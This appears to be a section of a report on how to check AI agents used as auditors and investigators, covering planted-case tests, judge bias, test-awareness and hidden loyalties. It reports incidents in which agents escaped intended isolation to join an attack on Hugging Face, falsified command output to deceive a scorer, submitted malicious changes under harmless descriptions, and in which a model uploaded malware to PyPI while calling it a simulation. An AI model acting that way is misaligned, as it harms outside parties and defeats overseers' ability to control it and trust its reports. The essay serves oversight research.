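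Order affects how people use AI summaries too. In the experiment in *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people judged products after reading an AI summary and other users' reviews. Whichever they read first anchored their opinion. Reviews could later displace an opinion formed from the summary, but a summary could not displace one formed from reviews. Participants often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. The result favors letting human checkers read the documents before the agent's report, although the participants were judging products online rather than auditing.

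A firm can't afford to have people repeat everything an agent does, but it could have them repeat a random sample of cases and the most serious findings. Each checker would start from the original documents and a neutral question, and record her conclusion before seeing the agent's. For the remaining cases, she could see the agent's finding from the start, but her agreement would then be little evidence of how often the agent is right.

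The firm should record the two kinds of check separately. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, does this for a doctor's checks of AI verdicts. It labels every rate it reports as an "endorsement" if the doctor saw the AI's verdict and did not object, or a "measurement" if the verdict was hidden. If an audit firm reported that its staff agreed with 95% of an agent's findings, readers could tell from the same label whether the staff had reached those conclusions themselves.

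## Planted cases and records from real use of AI investigators

People who check an agent's findings may repeat its mistakes, and a masked comparison can't detect a bias that affects both runs. A planted case can reveal these errors because whoever built it knows the answer. But an ordinary planted case measures accuracy rather than bias, and an agent can make many errors without favoring anyone.

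### Matched cases

An operator can measure partiality by planting cases in matched pairs that differ only in who did wrong. Suppose a software supplier has billed a client twice for the same licenses. The supplier is the company that built the agent in one version of the file and a competitor in the other. A separate, fresh session judges each version.

For example, the agent might catch the double billing in 80 of 100 files about the competitor, but in only 65 of the matching files about its developer. Suppose this means it catches both versions in 60 pairs, only the competitor's in 20, only the developer's in 5, and neither in 15. If the supplier's identity made no difference, the 25 pairs in which the agent catches only one version should divide about equally between the competitor and the developer. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 5, in either direction, would occur by chance about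 once in 245 tries.

The operator also needs pairs in which the billing is correct, because a biased agent can accuse an innocent competitor as well as excuse its developer. A third version with an invented supplier would help show whether the agent is too easy on one company or too hard on the other. As with Houston's planted cases, the operator needs to count "can't tell" answers separately.

The file has to remain plausible after the swap. If the competitor doesn't sell that kind of software, the agent may react to the mismatch rather than the name. The result also applies only to the parties that someone thought to include.

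No published test of AI auditors appears to use matched cases in this way. The closest work plants errors without varying who made them.

### Errors planted in scientific papers

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Each paper had one clean copy and three altered copies, most with four errors. The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general consistency, and ranged from subtle to blatant. One altered abstract mentioned 140 dwarf galaxies when the study covered only 14. The papers came out after the models' training ended, so no model could have memorized the original text.

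The researchers tested 12 AI reviewers. Some received a one-sentence request for a referee report, while others received detailed instructions about what to check. The table shows the percentage of planted errors that the main systems found.

| Reviewer | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6 | 76.7 |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61.3 | 81.1 |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 61.0 | 73.3 |
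| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed instructions | 53.3 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed instructions | 37.3 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5 | 63.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 36.7 | 43.9 |
| Claude Code, one sentence | 28.8 | 34.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9 | 11.1 |

Two small models that other researchers had trained specifically to review papers found less than 3% of the errors in either field.

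Skepthical, which had the highest score in astrophysics, is the researchers' own system. They fixed its design the day before the astrophysics papers appeared, which is a sensible protection against tuning it to the test. But its lead depends on the comparison. With a shorter set of instructions, GPT-5.5 found 68.9% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.1% in machine learning, and neither figure differs significantly from Skepthical's. (In astrophysics, 17% of GPT-5.5's complaints about clean papers were then false, compared with 3% for Skepthical.)

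Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could download the papers an author cited but never did. Another system, Skepthical, had to read them. It found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%. In machine learning, the requirement made no clear difference, perhaps because the models' training had already covered the literature. Operators who want an agent to check original documents should therefore require it to.

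For most systems, fewer than 10% of the complaints about clean copies were clearly wrong. This figure is less reliable than the detection rates because real papers can contain mistakes that nobody planted. The votes of three AI judges had correlations of only 0.32 to 0.58 when they judged whether general complaints about clean papers were valid, compared with at least 0.90 when they judged whether a review had found a planted error. The innocent files in an audit test can also contain unplanted problems, so someone should verify them before using them.

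### Did the judges favor related reviewers?

The judges that scored the reviews came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which also built most of the reviewers. A Claude judge might therefore have given too much credit to reviews by Claude. Zubeldia and colleagues tested this on the eight reviewers that used only one company's model. For each, they calculated

*r*(judge from the same company) − average of *r*(the other two judges),

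where *r* is the share of planted errors that a judge thought the reviewer had found. Favoritism would make the result positive. The average was −1.4 percentage points in astrophysics and −0.2 in machine learning, and the statistical uncertainty left no room for an average bias of even one point in the reviewers' favor.

This seems to conflict with Awuni and colleagues, who found that judges favor answers from their own model family. But their judges compared open-ended answers, whereas these judges compared each review with an exact description of the planted error, which leaves little room for preference. The test also can't detect a preference that all three judges share, such as one for a certain style of review.

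One of the researchers checked 132 of the judges' decisions on a single paper without seeing their verdicts, and agreed with 127. In the other five, the judges had credited a reviewer with finding an error that the researcher thought it had missed, so the published detection rates may be slightly too high.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Researchers know where a planted error is, but they have to find the errors in an agent's own report. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied 135 papers that nine AI agents had written about open scientific problems. An AI judge had audited the papers for integrity and passed only 21. Most of these failures turned out not to be fabrication, although people often describe them that way.

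Alfaqeeh and colleagues took 211 numerical claims from 18 of the papers and looked for their sources in the agents' files. They could trace 158 of the claims and found no source for six. The other 47 used numbers that were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measurement or run. One paper reported a cost multiplier of 1.57, but the only matching number in the files was a timing of 1.57 seconds.

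Searching the files for a reported number rarely catches this kind of error. In the two samples of claims, a simple search accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported claims. The researchers therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around a number with the labels in the files. It certified 85 claims, of which 78 were traceable. But 80 of the 126 claims it didn't certify were also traceable, so an operator should send uncertified claims to a person rather than treat them as false.

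Claude Opus 5.5, doing the same job, recognized more of the traceable claims than the program did, but it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported claims, while the program accepted seven. Among claims that the researchers had not used to tune any method, Claude and the program both accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable.

### A stable verdict from one judge

The AI judge in that benchmark graded each of the 135 papers four times, and its overall integrity verdict varied for only 11 of them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers. It was also highly consistent with itself, but it passed 12 of the 30, while the original judge had passed six. Repeating a judgment with the same model can therefore make it look much more reliable than it is. Nobody has determined which judge was more accurate.

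The original judge ran in OpenAI's Codex software and gave OpenAI's agents the best results, which might look like favoritism. The table shows how often each judge failed the agents on individual integrity criteria.

| Company behind the agent | Original judge | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of open-weight models | 27.6% | 23.9% |

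Anthropic's judge, Claude, ranked the groups in the same order, which is good evidence that OpenAI's lead did not depend on having a judge from the same company. Claude was more lenient toward all three groups. Its failure rate for Anthropic's agents dropped the most in percentage points, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The proportional drop was largest for OpenAI's agents, at almost two-thirds, compared with about half for Anthropic's. The judges also used different software and had different access to files, so this small comparison can neither establish nor rule out a bias toward the judge's own company.

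### Correct answers without evidence

In the simulated bank that Yun and colleagues used, the acting agents cited documents by short labels such as "in-3". A reader can't tell which document "in-3" refers to without a table linking labels to records. In 28 of the 64 cases, the question about citations depended on such a link. When the table was missing, the right answer was that the file didn't settle the question.

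Yun and colleagues found that the two models rarely gave that answer:

| Reader | Unsupported answers without the table | Of these, matched the full record | Supported answers with the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 28 | 22 | 24 of 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21 of 28 | 12 | 21 of 28 |

With the table, the number of Sonnet's answers that matched the full record rose only from 46 to 49 out of 64, but the number justified by its file rose from 26 to 49. Agreement between the models didn't guarantee that an answer was supported, because in 11 cases both gave a correct but unsupported answer. A simple program that matched text and looked up the labels made no mistakes with or without the table, so an operator shouldn't use a language model for this step.

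Correct guesses can hide partiality because guesses tend to follow expectations. An agent that expects the purchasing manager to be guilty will be right whenever he is, and it will do well on planted cases if most of the suspects are guilty. The operator should therefore score whether the verdict is correct and, separately, whether the cited records support it. In matched cases where the supplier is either the agent's developer or a competitor, the agent might catch the same number of frauds by each but cite documents against its developer and only guess against the competitor.

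Tracing findings in this way can't reveal evidence that the agent left out. Every citation in a report can be accurate even if the agent ignored the documents that would have cleared the suspect.

### When the agent recognizes a test

Houston's examiners may have become more cautious when they recognized a planted case, and AI models can also recognize tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioral tests. The rate was higher in some of the most important scenarios, such as those about resisting shutdown. Recognized tests are therefore not a random sample, and discarding them could remove the most informative cases.

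If a model can tell it is being tested, even excellent results are open to doubt. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way, Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. AISI still advised caution about these results, partly because models were becoming more aware of evaluations.

Models don't always behave better when they think they are in a test. In one real incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python programs, while repeatedly calling the situation a simulation. When Anthropic later recreated the situation in an actual simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models were in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. We can't tell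 from the lower rate alone whether they are safer than Mythos 5 or better at noticing a test.

An audit agent that believes a fraud case is invented may take more care because someone is scoring it, or accuse people more freely because no real person will suffer. An operator who doesn't know which effect is stronger can't correct for it.

A model's remarks are also a poor measure of whether it recognizes a test. Mythos 5 said that it was in a simulation while it was on the real internet, and another model might recognize a test without mentioning it. A better approach is to mix planted and genuine files, give them to fresh sessions of the same model, and ask which ones were planted. If the model does better than chance, its explanations may reveal which details distinguished the planted files. Making one small change to a real file, as Zubeldia and colleagues did, probably leaves fewer clues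 than inventing a whole company.

### Hidden loyalties

A model could also have acquired a loyalty in training that it doesn't disclose, such as a tendency to protect its developer. Someone might have instilled this loyalty deliberately, or it might have arisen by accident.

Masking may miss a hidden loyalty because the operator has to guess whose identity to mask. If the operator hides the client's name but the agent favors the client's bank, the bias will affect both the masked and unmasked runs. A product name, an address or a turn of phrase might also trigger it. Matched planted cases require the same guesswork, but they can at least include the obvious candidates, such as the agent's developer and the firm that operates it.

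Published auditing exercises suggest that finding a model's hidden aim depends heavily on access to the model. In a 2025 exercise, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth team could only use the model as a customer would, and failed. An audit firm that rents a model usually has the same limited access as the fourth team. It also has less reason to search, because nobody has told it that the model has a hidden aim.

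Unplanned tendencies may be harder to find, even for a developer. Anthropic's testing before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's conduct in the PyPI incident. The company later searched its training data for the origin of the model's biased reasoning and could not identify a single cause. The bias wasn't a hidden loyalty, since it served the model's task and not an outside party, but the case shows that a developer with complete access may still be unable to explain a model's bias.

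### OpenAI's model reviews OpenAI's agents

Few cases of AI investigators with a conflict of interest seem to be public. Two well-documented cases come from security incidents at AI companies in 2026, so they may not be typical of company audits.

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to exchange messages, although the company had meant to isolate them. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

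The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They couldn't read it all, so they delegated much of the analysis to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents". They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the three investigators, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to an unreleased OpenAI model.

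METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description. The first AI reviewer did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI reviewer thought the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators saw no evidence that either reviewer had lied or intentionally played down the deception.

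This looks like self-preference, but Sol might be equally lenient toward any agent that explains its actions. To find out, someone could have Sol review similar misconduct by an unrelated model, and have an unrelated model review the OpenAI transcripts. If Sol is as lenient toward the unrelated model as it was toward the OpenAI agents, the agents' explanations are a more likely cause than self-preference.

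In more than 7% of the transcripts used as evidence, agents had falsified the output of some commands while testing ways to deceive the program that scored their work. The falsifications the investigators found were small and easy to notice. But a reviewer who traces a finding to a record can still be wrong if the agent under investigation could alter that record.

The human investigators were also under pressures that even an impartial AI reviewer would not have removed. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information, and their agreement with the company limited them to seven questions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators had influenced its drafting and redaction decisions.

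### Claude reviews Claude

Anthropic used its own models to search for incidents in which Claude had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a group of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan had flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

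The four known incidents acted as a small set of planted cases, and the search found all of them again. But a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew beforehand what these incidents looked like. Adding several hundred invented incidents of different kinds to the 9.2 million transcripts would have been a much better test of whether Claude overlooks misconduct by Claude.

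Anthropic at first relied too much on the account of the suspect, Claude. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had regularly written that the internet was a simulation. Anthropic later concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased toward that view, and that the company should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. An AI monitor that Anthropic tested would have made a similar mistake and missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's argument that nothing was real.

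Fresh sessions of Mythos 5 did much better with the same evidence. Anthropic showed them the result of each action separately, without the earlier reasoning, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. They classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion about only 1%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because nobody had asked the original model this question, and it did not address it in 27% of its steps. But in the other 72%, it treated the results as part of the simulation.

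This is one of the closest real examples of blind re-examination by an AI model. It suggests that a fresh session of the same model can correct errors that come from the context, even though it is a weak check on errors that come from training.

A reviewer could likewise judge an agent's actions before reading the agent's explanation of them. In another experiment by Yun and colleagues, adding the acting agent's account to the log did not help the readers find where a piece of information had come from. Luna's score fell from 60 to 55 out of 64, and Sonnet's from 64 to 63. The reviewer may still need the explanation to judge intent, so they should probably see it later.

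Anthropic has also asked METR to investigate the four incidents independently. The agreement initially gives METR eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the incident period, and permission to question employees about confidential matters. If METR uses Claude to read those transcripts, part of the conflict of interest will remain.
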